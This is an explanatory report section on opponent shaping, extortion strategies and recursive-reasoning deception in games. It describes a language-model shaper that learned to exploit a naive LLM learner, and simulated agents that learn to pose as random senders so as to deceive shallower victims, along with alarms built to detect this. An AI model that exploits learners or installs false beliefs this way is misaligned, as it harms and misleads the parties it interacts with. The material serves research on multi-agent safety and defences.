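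$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the other term rewards each for pedalling forwards. Rider 1's loss changes with x at a rate of 2(x + y) − 2, and rider 2's loss changes with y at the same rate. Both rates are zero when x + y = 1, so naive learners that reach any such point stay there. The two losses then add up to 0, but they can differ. At x = 1 and y = 0, rider 1's loss is −1 and rider 2's is 1.

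Now suppose both riders use LOLA with a learning rate of α, and start at a point where x + y = 1.

1. Rider 1 predicts that a naive rider 2 would change y by −α(2(x + y) − 2), which is currently zero.
2. By the same formula, each unit that rider 1 adds to x would make rider 2 lower y by 2α.
3. Rider 1's loss would fall by about 2 for each unit by which y fell, so it expects to gain 4α for each unit it adds to x. Adding a little to x has no direct cost at this point.
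4. Rider 1 therefore pedals harder. Rider 2 makes the same calculation and also pedals harder.

With α = 0.1, each rider adds 0.04 in the first step, which brings the total force to 1.08. They go on pushing until the direct cost outweighs the gain they expect, which happens when

$$x + y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}$$

For α = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9 instead of 0. If α is 1/4 or more, the total force grows without limit. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped in return.

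The expectation is correct if the other rider is a naive learner. With α = 0.1, the total force settles at 1.125, but the LOLA rider keeps adding 0.025 to its force at every step and the naive rider keeps reducing its force by the same amount, indefinitely. The LOLA rider's loss keeps falling and the naive rider's keeps rising. The same rule therefore produces exploitation against a naive learner and simulation error against a copy of itself.

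### Making shaping stable or consistent

One way to prevent arrogance is to drop the shaping term. An older method, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, anticipates the other agent's next step but treats that step as something it can't influence. This is partly realistic, because the other agent won't see LookAhead's new parameters until the following step. LookAhead stays at the points where x + y = 1, but it mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the part of LOLA that encourages cooperation.

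Stable Opponent Shaping combines the two methods:

$$\xi_p = \xi_0 - p\,\alpha\,\chi$$

Here $\xi_0$ is the LookAhead adjustment, χ is the shaping term, and the agents subtract α times $\xi_p$ from their parameters. Setting p = 1 gives LOLA, and p = 0 gives LookAhead. The algorithm chooses p at every step, lowering it whenever shaping would otherwise turn the agents against the LookAhead direction. It also shrinks p towards zero when the ordinary learning gradients are small, that is, when the agents are close to a point where naive learners would stop.

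Letcher and colleagues prove that agents using their method will converge to a stable resting point if they start close to it and the learning rate is small enough. They also prove that the method can converge only to resting points of the original game, which LOLA does not guarantee. In experiments, agents using the method cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma as well as LOLA agents did, and their losses in the tandem game averaged 0.

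These results concern stability, and a stable outcome can still be a poor one. In the tandem game, the riders' combined loss is lowest, at −0.5, when x + y = 1/2, but neither rider would stop there. When two agents use the method, each still falsely assumes, as in LOLA, that the other is a naive learner. The algorithm only limits how far they act on that assumption.

Letcher and colleagues had suggested that this false assumption might cause the arrogance. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *COLA*, first by extending LOLA to higher levels, where each agent assumes the other is one level below it. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, adding levels makes the problem worse. Starting from x + y = 1, a naive learner doesn't move, LOLA takes a step of 4, and the next two levels take steps of 12 and 28. At lower learning rates, the steps converge as levels are added,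 and the agents' assumptions about each other then match what they do.

COLA looks for such agreement directly. It trains two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, to produce updates that satisfy

$$f_1 = -\alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} L^1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} L^2(\theta_1 + f_1,\, \theta_2)$$

Each agent's update is then correct given the other's actual update rule, and neither has to imagine an endless series of levels. But Willi and colleagues prove that consistency does not remove the arrogance. For any learning rate, no pair of linear, consistent rules in the tandem game keeps the agents at more than one of the points where x + y = 1.

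Consistency reduces the damage. With α = 0.1, the consistent rule, which the higher levels approach, settles at a total force of about 1.17, where the average loss is 0.2, less than half of LOLA's. The remaining problem seems to be a real conflict of interest. A rider who pushes harder than the other gets a larger share, so both have a reason to push even when their predictions are accurate. Willi and colleagues call this a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

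They also compared the methods in other games, varying how large a learning step each agent expected the other to take. When agents expected large steps, COLA came close to the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. It was the only method that consistently led to an even split in a simple bargaining game, where one player offers $5 or $2 out of $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the game of chicken, agents trained with Stable Opponent Shaping or the standard approximation of LOLA crashed, while those trained with COLA swerved. When agents expected small steps, they defected in the prisoner's dilemma and settled on the uneven split in the bargaining game under every method. COLA also requires the other agent's payoffs and parameters, as basic LOLA does.

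### Extortion

An agent can exploit a learner without knowing its parameters or learning anything itself. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe strategies that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains from cooperation. In the version of the game used here, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the two players' average payoffs, player X can enforce

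$$s_X - 1 = k\,(s_Y - 1)$$

where k is the extortion factor. With k = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the victim above the 1 point that both would get from constant defection.

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. It uses that round's payoffs to calculate d = (its own payoff − 1) − 3 × (the victim's payoff − 1). If it cooperated in that round, it cooperates again with probability 1 + d/26. If it defected, it cooperates with probability d/26.

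| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Victim's payoff | d | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, d/26 is the difference between the extortioner's chance of cooperating next and its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these differences must average zero, because the extortioner's average chance of cooperating equals the rate at which it cooperates. The average of d is therefore also zero, which is the relation above with k = 3. This argument doesn't depend on the victim's strategy, so the victim can't change the relation by playing differently.

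The victim can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the victim averages 21/11, or about 1.91, a round and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73.

When k = 1, the relation makes the two payoffs equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it. Reciprocity and extortion are therefore closely related. Both reward the other player for cooperating, but an extortioner keeps a larger share of the gains.

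A victim who always defects reduces both players' payoffs to 1 a round. The victim loses about 0.91 a round and the extortioner about 2.73. Press and Dyson conclude that a player who simply adapts to raise its own payoff will give in, and that only one with a theory of mind can do better. Such a player sees that the extortioner has more to lose, and can hold out for a better share. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Holding out works only if the extortioner notices and can change its strategy.

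Two extortioners do badly together. If each tries to gain three times as much as the other, the only payoffs that satisfy both relations are 1 and 1. The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, says they get into a rut of constant defection. This also limits how far extortion can spread, because when almost everyone is an extortioner, extortioners earn about 1 from each other while a player who always cooperates earns 1.91. Extortioners could avoid the problem by recognising and sparing each other, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because opponents would evolve to counteract it.

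### Learning to exploit a learner

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) shows that an agent can learn, through trial and error, strategies similar to those Press and Dyson derived mathematically. The method treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. In each move of that game, the shaper chooses a policy and plays an episode with it, and the opponent then updates its own policy. The shaper tries to maximise its total score over many updates, so it can accept a loss now to teach the opponent behaviour that raises the shaper's score later. The shaper doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule or calculate LOLA's derivatives.

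Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough. It then rediscovered extortion, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). When two such shapers trained together, they settled into something like tit-for-tat and cooperated.

The shaper also exploited LOLA, which second-order LOLA had failed to do. With payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, the shaper averaged −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09. A player who always defects in this game never gets less than −2, so LOLA would have done better to ignore its opponent and defect every time. A strict extortioner can't profit while pushing its victim below −2, because it gets more than the mutual-defection payoff only if its victim does too. A learner can fall below that payoff if the shaper keeps changing its behaviour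 and the learner always adapts to what the shaper did before.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models could do the same. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The model received the rules and payoffs as text and answered with a single letter, such as C or D, without writing out any reasoning. One copy was the shaper and another a naive learner. Training repeated these steps:

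1. The two copies played an episode of 20 rounds.
2. The learner updated its weights to raise its score, based on that episode.
3. They played further episodes, with the learner updating after each, until they had played five.
4. The shaper then updated its own weights to raise its total score over all five episodes.

The learner's prompt included only the last round's outcome. The shaper's prompt also included counts of how often each outcome had occurred since the first of the five episodes, so the shaper could see how the learner was changing.

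The games were the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, chicken and stag hunt, plus a modified prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players got 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. In chicken, both players got 2 if they swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

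| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated while the shaper defected in nearly every round. With these payoffs, any extortion strategy could earn at most about 3.67, because a victim that can do no better than 1 has no reason to cooperate. The shaper earned more by withdrawing its cooperation in stages. Both copies cooperated often at the start, and the shaper quickly cut back its cooperation. It then held steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, before slowly withdrawing the rest.

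The learner could have secured at least 1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and an average of 0 in matching pennies by choosing at random. A guaranteed minimum like those in the poker research would therefore have prevented most of its losses in these two games. It would not have helped in chicken, where the shaper stopped swerving early in training. After that, the most the learner could get was 1, by swerving. A minimum of 1 would also not protect the victim of Press and Dyson's extortioner, because the victim already gets 1.91.

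Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but the advantage came from how the two models initially played. When the opponent used different letters for its moves, which changed how it played at first, the better-informed learner always ended up swerving and scored 1.

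The shaper also succeeded when learners started out more cooperative or less cooperative, and when the researchers reworded the prompt. The result was weakest when they presented the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as a table. The shaper then averaged 3.50 and the learner averaged 0.53, but the learner's average was still lower than it would have got by always defecting.

These experiments used one small model, a choice between two letters, and opponents that learned naively. None pitted two language-model shapers against each other. The final scores reflect each pair at the end of training, so we don't know whether the learner would have escaped with more training. This kind of exploitation works only on an agent that keeps learning from its interactions with others. A language model whose weights don't change after release would be safe from this method, though perhaps not from a version that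 used what the model remembers within a conversation.

Shaping raised both players' payoffs in the other two games. In stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other tries for the stag and 1 if the other also hunts a hare, and a player who tries for the stag alone gets nothing. Pairs of naive learners settled on hares in 90 per cent of runs, but every pair with a shaper settled on the stag. Shaping did not harm the learner here, because the same outcome was best for both players.

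In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues first had to change the shaper's interests. They raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. With these payoffs, two naive learners still ended in mutual defection, but the shaper got the learner to cooperate in every run, which nearly tripled the learner's payoff. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. With that reward, the shaper does better by cooperating whatever the learner does, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

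## Ultimatum game: a sender that pretends to be random

An opponent shaper profits by changing what another agent learns, usually over many episodes. An agent that models another's reasoning well can do something similar within a single game by changing what the other believes. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated a case of this in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the journal version of their 2024 paper on deception. Their deceiver reasons one level deeper than its victim and tries only to earn as much as it can. It is not instructed to deceive or rewarded for deception itself.

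### The players

In each of the 12 rounds of Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money with a receiver. If the receiver rejects the proposal, both get nothing for that round. The sender has eleven possible offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The game is mixed-motive because both players lose from a rejection, but each wants the larger share.

The level-0 senders come in three types. A random sender makes each of the eleven offers equally often, whatever the receiver does. The other two are threshold senders, which care only about what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. If the receiver accepts, a threshold sender values the outcome at

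$$1 - \text{offer} - \text{threshold}$$

so the first type will go as high as 0.9 and the second as high as 0.5. Both open close to 0. When the receiver rejects an offer, they treat it as too low and offer more. When the receiver accepts, they treat the offer as the most they need to give.

The level-1 receiver knows that these three types exist and tries to work out which one it faces. The level-2 sender has one of the same two thresholds, but it models the receiver as a level-1 agent, so it can predict what the receiver will conclude from each offer.

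### Why the receiver treats the types differently

Suppose a threshold sender offers 0.1 with ten rounds left and raises its offer by 0.1 after each rejection. A receiver that accepts 0.1 every time earns 1 unit in total. If it instead rejects the first four offers and then accepts 0.5 in each of the last six rounds, it earns 3, so it gains by rejecting low offers early.

Against a random sender, rejecting an offer of 0.1 loses the receiver 0.1 and has no effect on the next offer. The receiver should therefore accept every offer, which earns it an average of 0.5 a round. If it has a minimum of its own, it accepts anything above that.

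Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, ran a similar version of the game and found that the receiver could usually tell a random sender from a threshold sender after the first offer. The receiver then got threshold senders to raise their offers over about six rounds. A receiver with no minimum of its own settled for 0.5.

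### The disguise

A level-2 sender can foresee that if it opens at 0, the receiver will recognise it as a threshold sender and start rejecting its offers. It would earn more if the receiver took it for a random sender, so it opens with an offer that a threshold sender would hardly ever make.

We can work through the first update with invented numbers. Suppose the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of one third, and that a threshold sender of either type opens at 0.3 only 1 per cent of the time. A random sender does so one time in eleven. After an opening offer of 0.3, Bayes's rule gives

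$$P(\text{random} \mid 0.3) = \frac{1/11}{1/11 + 0.01 + 0.01} \approx 0.82$$

The equal starting probabilities cancel out. If threshold senders open at 0 in 80 per cent of games, the probability of the random type after an opening offer of 0 would instead have been about 5 per cent.

The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a run of low offers as any other particular sequence, so low offers expose the sender only if a threshold sender would be more likely to make them. In the 2024 simulations, threshold senders almost always made the offer they valued most, which was 0 after an acceptance. We calculate from the settings that such a sender would offer 0.1 only about once in 22,000 rounds, so even a steady 0.1 looked random. The deceptive sender opened at between 0.1 and 0.4 and then kept repeating the smallest offer the receiver would accept. When Alon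 and colleagues made all the non-random senders much more erratic, the receiver still took the deceiver for a random sender but was less sure.

In the 2026 simulations, the receiver assigned the highest probability to the random type in all 12 rounds. The level-2 sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and the one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70 per cent more. The receiver did not detect the deception or change its behaviour. The sender's only loss was its generous opening offer.

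The sender's plan also depended on the receiver believing that random senders might exist. If that plan isn't available, Alon and colleagues expect some other deception to take its place whenever the victim treats another type better than the deceiver's real type. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes one in which a buyer shows interest in the item it wants less, so that the seller misjudges its preferences.

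### What counts as deception

In 2024, Alon and colleagues defined a deceptive policy by three conditions, and the journal version adds a fourth:

1. The policy pays. The deceiver expects to earn at least as much from it as from any other policy.
2. It installs a false belief. For some part of the game, the victim considers a wrong type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type, and the deceiver knows that this is wrong.
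3. The victim acts on the false belief, to its own cost and the deceiver's benefit.
4. The victim remains unaware, because the deceiver reasons more deeply than it does.

An exact test of the third condition would compare the victim's reward with what it would have earned by reasoning two levels deeper, deep enough to see through the trick. The victim can't make that comparison, so Alon and colleagues use the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected, given its beliefs. This is only an estimate, because a sender that really is random but happens to make several low offers also leaves the receiver with less than it expected.

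The fourth condition makes greater depth part of the definition of deception, so these simulations can't show that deception requires it. The condition also excludes some ordinary cases. For example, two poker players who reason equally deeply can bluff each other, because neither can see the other's cards.

The definition is also broad enough to cover the level-1 receiver's rejections. Alon and colleagues count these as deceptive because a receiver that would profit from any offer is acting as if low offers were unacceptable. But a level-0 sender has no beliefs about the receiver that could be false, so it seems clearer to call this exploitation, which doesn't require a false belief. Under either name, the receiver takes advantage of a shallower agent, much as the level-2 sender takes advantage of the receiver.

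### An alarm for opponents outside the model

A level-1 receiver has no model of a level-2 sender, but it can still notice that none of its hypotheses fits. The aleph mechanism, named after the Hebrew letter in the paper's title, turns this into a test that the receiver repeats every round:

1. For each type of sender it knows about, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers of the same length as the real one.
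2. It compresses each simulated sequence with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files, and does the same to the real sequence. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real sequence shrinks unusually much or unusually little compared with a type's simulated ones, the receiver rules out that type.
3. It also simulates the total reward it should have received from each type by now. If its real total is unusually high or low, it rules out that type.
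4. A type that the receiver has ruled out stays ruled out for the rest of the game.
5. Once no types remain, the receiver rejects every further offer.

Two settings, δ for the compression test and ω for the reward test, determine what counts as unusual. At ω = 0.1, the total reward must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. At ω = 0.3, it must lie between the 30th and 70th, so a higher ω makes the test stricter.

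Rejecting every offer hurts the receiver as well as the sender, so it is useful mainly as a threat. The threat works because the level-2 sender can simulate the receiver, including its alarm. The sender therefore still pretends to be random but has to be more convincing. It varies its offers to pass the compression test and makes enough generous ones to pass the reward test. When this is no longer profitable, it lets the alarm go off.

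With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total income to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. A lower ratio doesn't always mean more money for the receiver, since the ratio can also fall when both lose money. Alon and colleagues take the deceived receiver's income without the alarm to be 0.1 a round. Against the sender with the threshold of 0.1, most settings raised this income and one combination doubled it, but some others cut it by more than half.

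Against the sender with the threshold of 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only at δ = ω = 0.1. A random sender's offers average 0.5, and a sender that had to match this average would keep no more than its threshold. At stricter settings, the sender therefore avoids the game or soon triggers the alarm, and neither side earns much. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence. The receiver does escape exploitation, but it also loses a partner that would have been willing to offer 0.4.

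### False alarms

The alarm also goes off against honest random senders. The chance of this during the game is below one half with both settings at 0.1, and close to 1 at the strictest settings. A receiver without the alarm earns an average of 0.5 a round from a random sender. Even lenient settings reduce this to about 0.4, and strict ones reduce it to almost nothing.

The design explains much of this. In any given round, a real random sender's total falls outside the permitted range about 20 per cent of the time at ω = 0.1 and about 60 per cent at ω = 0.3. The receiver repeats the test every round with the same cut-off, and a single failure excludes the type for good. The confidence intervals of Li and Huang's poker agent avoid this problem, but they need far more than 12 observations.

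Whether the alarm is worthwhile depends on which senders the receiver expects to meet. With the alarm, the receiver loses at least 0.1 a round against a random sender and gains 0.1 against the deceiver with the lower threshold, doubling its income from that deceiver. On these figures, it would have to meet such deceivers at least as often as random senders to break even.

A fixed minimum might do better than the alarm, and it doesn't require the receiver to work out whether the sender is lying. In the 2024 version of the game, some receivers valued only what they got above 0.35, so the level-2 sender had to offer them 0.4. A receiver that rejects everything below 0.4 would still average about 0.45 a round from a random sender. This is better than the alarm's results against both a random sender and a deceiver, although the two versions of the game have different settings. But the receiver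 must choose its minimum without knowing how much the sender can give up, and it would never reach an agreement with a sender that insists on keeping 0.7.

As described, the alarm can also go off when there is no deception. The reward test rejects totals that are too high, so a receiver could stop cooperating with a partner who is unexpectedly generous. Alon and colleagues note that the test could ignore high totals, but that generosity may be the first stage of a trick. An accident can also set off the alarm, and cooperation cannot resume afterwards. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the behaviour fits, or sending a warning first if the players can communicate.

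They also propose using a similar alarm to detect when someone is using a language model to manipulate its users, by comparing the model's output with the output expected in that context. This would be harder than in the ultimatum game, where the receiver knows exactly how a random sender behaves and still often mistakes one for a deceiver.

### Responding without breaking off

In a zero-sum game, an agent that has detected an unknown opponent can switch to the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Alon and colleagues tested this in a game where chance selects one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does, and they see their payoffs only at the end. Each number in the tables is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

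| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the row player knows that the table is number 1. A level-0 row player treats the column player as random and plays top, which averages 2 instead of 2/3. A level-1 column player infers from top that the table is number 1 and chooses the middle, where it loses nothing. A level-2 row player therefore opens with bottom. The column player concludes that the table is number 2, chooses left and loses 4. The difference between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points.

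A level-3 column player expects this trick and chooses right, which gains it 2 whenever the row player plays bottom. The level-2 deceiver, now the victim, attributes the strange replies to noise. With the aleph mechanism, the deceiver notices that no level-1 player would behave this way and switches to top, whose worst result is 0 instead of −2. The column player's best reply is middle, and both get 0. The row player then plays as the honest level-0 player would. This response loses bargains in the ultimatum game, but a zero-sum game has no joint gains to lose.

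### When deeper reasoning helps the other side

Deeper recursive modelling looks dangerous in the ultimatum game, but the same kind of reasoning helped both sides of a trade in simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. Their game, Colored Trails, has three players on a board of coloured tiles. Each player has a goal tile and four coloured chips, and must hand in a chip of the matching colour to enter a tile. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each unused chip earns 5, and a player who falls short loses 10 for every remaining step. Two players each offer the third, the responder, an exchange of chips at the same time. The responder accepts the offer that raises her score most, or neither if both would lower it.

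A level-0 offerer learns from experience how often the responder accepts each offer. A level-1 offerer also considers what the responder wants and predicts what a level-0 rival will offer. The agents can fall back on a lower level if that level predicts their rival better.

In one of their examples, a level-0 offerer sees two trades that would each raise his own score by 70. One would also raise the responder's score by 55, while the other would lower it by 10. He ignores her score and picks one at random. A level-1 rival foresees this and compares two offers of his own:

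- If he keeps 75 and gives her 55, she may receive an equally good offer from the other side. He expects her to accept his three times out of four, which makes this offer worth 56.25 to him.
- If he keeps 70 and gives her 60, she is certain to accept, so this offer is worth 70.

He makes the second offer. Both offerers want only points for themselves, but the one who reasons more deeply gives the responder more because he has a competitor to beat.

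The same thing happened across thousands of simulated games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same across games, two level-0 offerers gained 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. With two level-2 offerers, the total rose from 51.4 to 56.9, but only the responder benefited. She gained 28.1, which was 6.7 more than before, while the offerers gained 14.4 each, which was 0.6 less. A single offerer still had an incentive to reason more deeply, since a level-1 offerer gained 16.8 against a level-0 rival, compared with 15.0 when both were at level 0. Level-2 offerers were more generous than level-1 offerers only when their rival was at level 1 or above. Reasoning at level 3 increased the offerer's gain but not the responder's, and level 4 made no further difference.

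Depth mattered much more when every game had a new board. Level-0 offerers then had no useful experience and asked for all the responder's chips. She always refused, so they gained nothing. A level-1 offerer competing with a level-0 offerer gained 22.0, and the responder gained too. The level-0 offerer was no worse off, because it would also have gained nothing against another level-0 offerer. In an earlier study, de Weerd and colleagues found that higher levels didn't raise scores when two players took turns making offers on the same board. They think this is partly because the players had more chances to learn what the other would accept.

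### The agent's goal and its depth

Both sets of simulations use selfish agents, so the difference in results must come from the games. The responder in Colored Trails sees both offers, knows what each is worth to her and has no later rounds to plan for. An offerer can't gain by misleading her, and if he offers too little, she can trade with his rival. The receiver in the ultimatum game also knows what each offer is worth, but has to guess what would happen if it refused. The sender exploits that guess, and the receiver has nobody else to deal with.

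Senders with the same threshold value money in the same way, but only the level-2 sender pretends to be random, so the depth of recursive modelling makes this deception possible. The effect of the goal is less clear because nobody in these studies varied the goal while keeping the depth fixed. Alon and colleagues argue that in a fully cooperative game, an agent would use the same ability to reveal information, since it would have no reason to hide anything.

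A simple calculation suggests that the sender's goal would matter. A level-2 sender that wanted to maximise the two players' combined income would not care how they split it, because every accepted offer adds up to 1. It might use the same disguise, since this prevents rejections. A sender that disliked having more than the receiver would prefer an even split if it minded each unit of advantage more than it valued half a unit of money, because each 0.1 it gave away would narrow the gap between them by 0.2. It could predict the receiver's beliefs just as well, but it would have no use for a disguise that let it offer less. Alon and colleagues (2024) mention such preferences but leave them to later research.

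## Ultimatum game: a receiver that suspects too much

The level-2 sender's disguise works because a level-1 receiver has no model of a sender who would pretend to be random. A level-3 receiver models the sender as a level-2 agent with beliefs about the receiver, so when an offer looks random, it considers that the sender may be pretending. When Alon and colleagues simulated this receiver in the same 12-round game in 2024, it worked out what the deceptive sender was doing.

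A level-3 receiver with no minimum of its own then bluffed back by rejecting low offers as if it were a receiver with a minimum of 0.35, and the sender believed it. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 raised its offers, but the sender with a threshold of 0.1 hardly changed because it was already offering more. A sender that falls for the bluff only has to offer 0.4, so it still keeps the larger share, but its advantage is smaller than against a level-1 receiver.

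### Slow to recognise a random sender

A receiver that knows about the disguise needs more evidence before it accepts that a sender really is random. The level-3 receiver took about five rounds on average to reach this conclusion, compared with about two for the level-1 receiver.

The delay reduces the receiver's earnings only slightly. Suppose the receiver rejects every offer below 0.4 while it is unsure. A random sender makes each of the offers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 one time in eleven, so the receiver loses 0.6/11, or about 0.055, per round on average. Over three extra rounds it loses about 0.16, out of the 6 it could expect to earn in the whole game.

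By this report's definition, the receiver's caution is prudent whether the sender is a deceiver or random, because the receiver can't know at the start which it faces and becomes less cautious once it has seen the evidence. Alon and colleagues call the caution prudent when the sender is a deceiver but irrationally paranoid when the sender is random.

### Accepting too little

The level-3 receiver does much worse against a level-0 threshold sender, which lowers its offer after an acceptance and raises it after a rejection. The receiver expects either a random sender or a level-2 one, and the threshold sender is neither.

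1. The sender opens at 0, as it almost always does.
2. A random sender would open at 0 one time in eleven. A level-2 sender would hardly ever do so, because a zero offer would give it away. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random.
3. Nobody can influence a random sender, so the receiver accepts nearly everything.
4. The sender therefore has no reason to raise its offers, and they stay low.

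A level-1 receiver would have pushed the same sender up to 0.5 in about six rounds. The level-3 receiver also has the knowledge to do this, because to predict a level-2 sender it has to simulate the level-1 receiver that this sender imagines, and that imagined receiver knows how threshold senders behave. But the level-3 receiver uses this knowledge only to predict how a level-2 sender would reason.

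Alon and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a friend who doesn't wave back in the street. Perhaps the friend didn't see you. With more recursion, you might think the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you there to upset you. The deeper interpretations in this example are also more hostile, but in the simulation, deeper recursion doesn't make the receiver more hostile. The receiver mistakenly prepares for a sophisticated schemer, sees behaviour that no schemer would show, and decides that there is nobody to bargain with. It therefore becomes docile and doesn't retaliate.

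### Beliefs that nobody tests

The receiver never rejects enough offers to find out that rejection works, so it never sees the evidence that would correct its beliefs. Game theorists' general concept for this is the self-confirming equilibrium. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens during play but can be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes.

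Suppose a receiver believes that a sender will offer 0.1 every round whatever the receiver does. It accepts 0.1 every round, and the sender, seeing this, keeps offering 0.1. The receiver predicts every offer correctly and is wrong only about what would follow a rejection, which it has no reason to try.

Levine and Fudenberg also claimed that, under certain further conditions on beliefs, such an equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010) disproved this with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, so untested errors can matter in more situations than the original theorem allowed.

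The level-3 receiver's case is worse than a self-confirming equilibrium, because its belief is wrong even about the offers it sees. A random sender's offers average 0.5, and the chance that all 12 would be 0.1 or lower is (2/11)¹², about one in 770 million. The receiver still believes the sender is random because Bayes's rule only compares the hypotheses it has, and the level-2 sender fits the offers even worse. The alarm from the previous section would probably catch this, but it would also make the receiver reject everything from then on, including the higher offers the sender would make in response.

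### Senders that make more mistakes

A setting called the temperature controls how reliably the non-random agents choose the option they value most. An agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\text{value}/\text{temperature}}$$

The main simulations used a temperature of 0.01, at which mistakes are very rare. Alon and colleagues repeated them at a temperature of 1, where a threshold sender is only about 10 per cent less likely to make an offer worth 0.1 less to it than its best offer. Every agent's behaviour then looks fairly random, and all the agents know this.

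At the low temperature, the level-3 receiver suspects that a random sender's erratic offers are a trick. At the high temperature, it attributes them to a low-threshold level-2 sender making mistakes. It rules out a high-threshold sender because the offers are too generous. Alon and colleagues conclude that ambiguous behaviour makes an observer suspicious only if the observer thinks it is intentional.

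That reading is reasonable, but the test supports it only indirectly. Alon and colleagues changed how noisy the agents were, and the receiver's interpretation changed too, but they didn't hold the noise fixed and vary what the receiver believed about its cause. The receiver also still misidentified the random sender, though more charitably.

The basic findings seem fairly robust within this game. Each pairing ran with 20 random seeds. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version, reports similar results with ten rounds and a temperature of 0.05.

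### The proposed link to paranoia

Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may come from too much theory of mind, when a person applies strategic reasoning to a partner who isn't being strategic. Psychologists have often explained it instead as a failure of theory of mind. Alon and colleagues also compare the trapped receiver to people with delusions who avoid situations that might prove them wrong. Their support for the hypothesis about paranoia comes from simulations.

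The simulations fit paranoia less well than the paper's abstract suggests. Paranoia involves a belief that others intend harm, but the level-3 receiver suspects a random sender of trickery for only about five rounds. It mistakes the threshold sender for a random one and, in the noisy version, the random sender for a benign one. None of these is a lasting false belief that a partner is malicious, and in the mistake that lowers its payoff most, the receiver doesn't suspect that partner at all.

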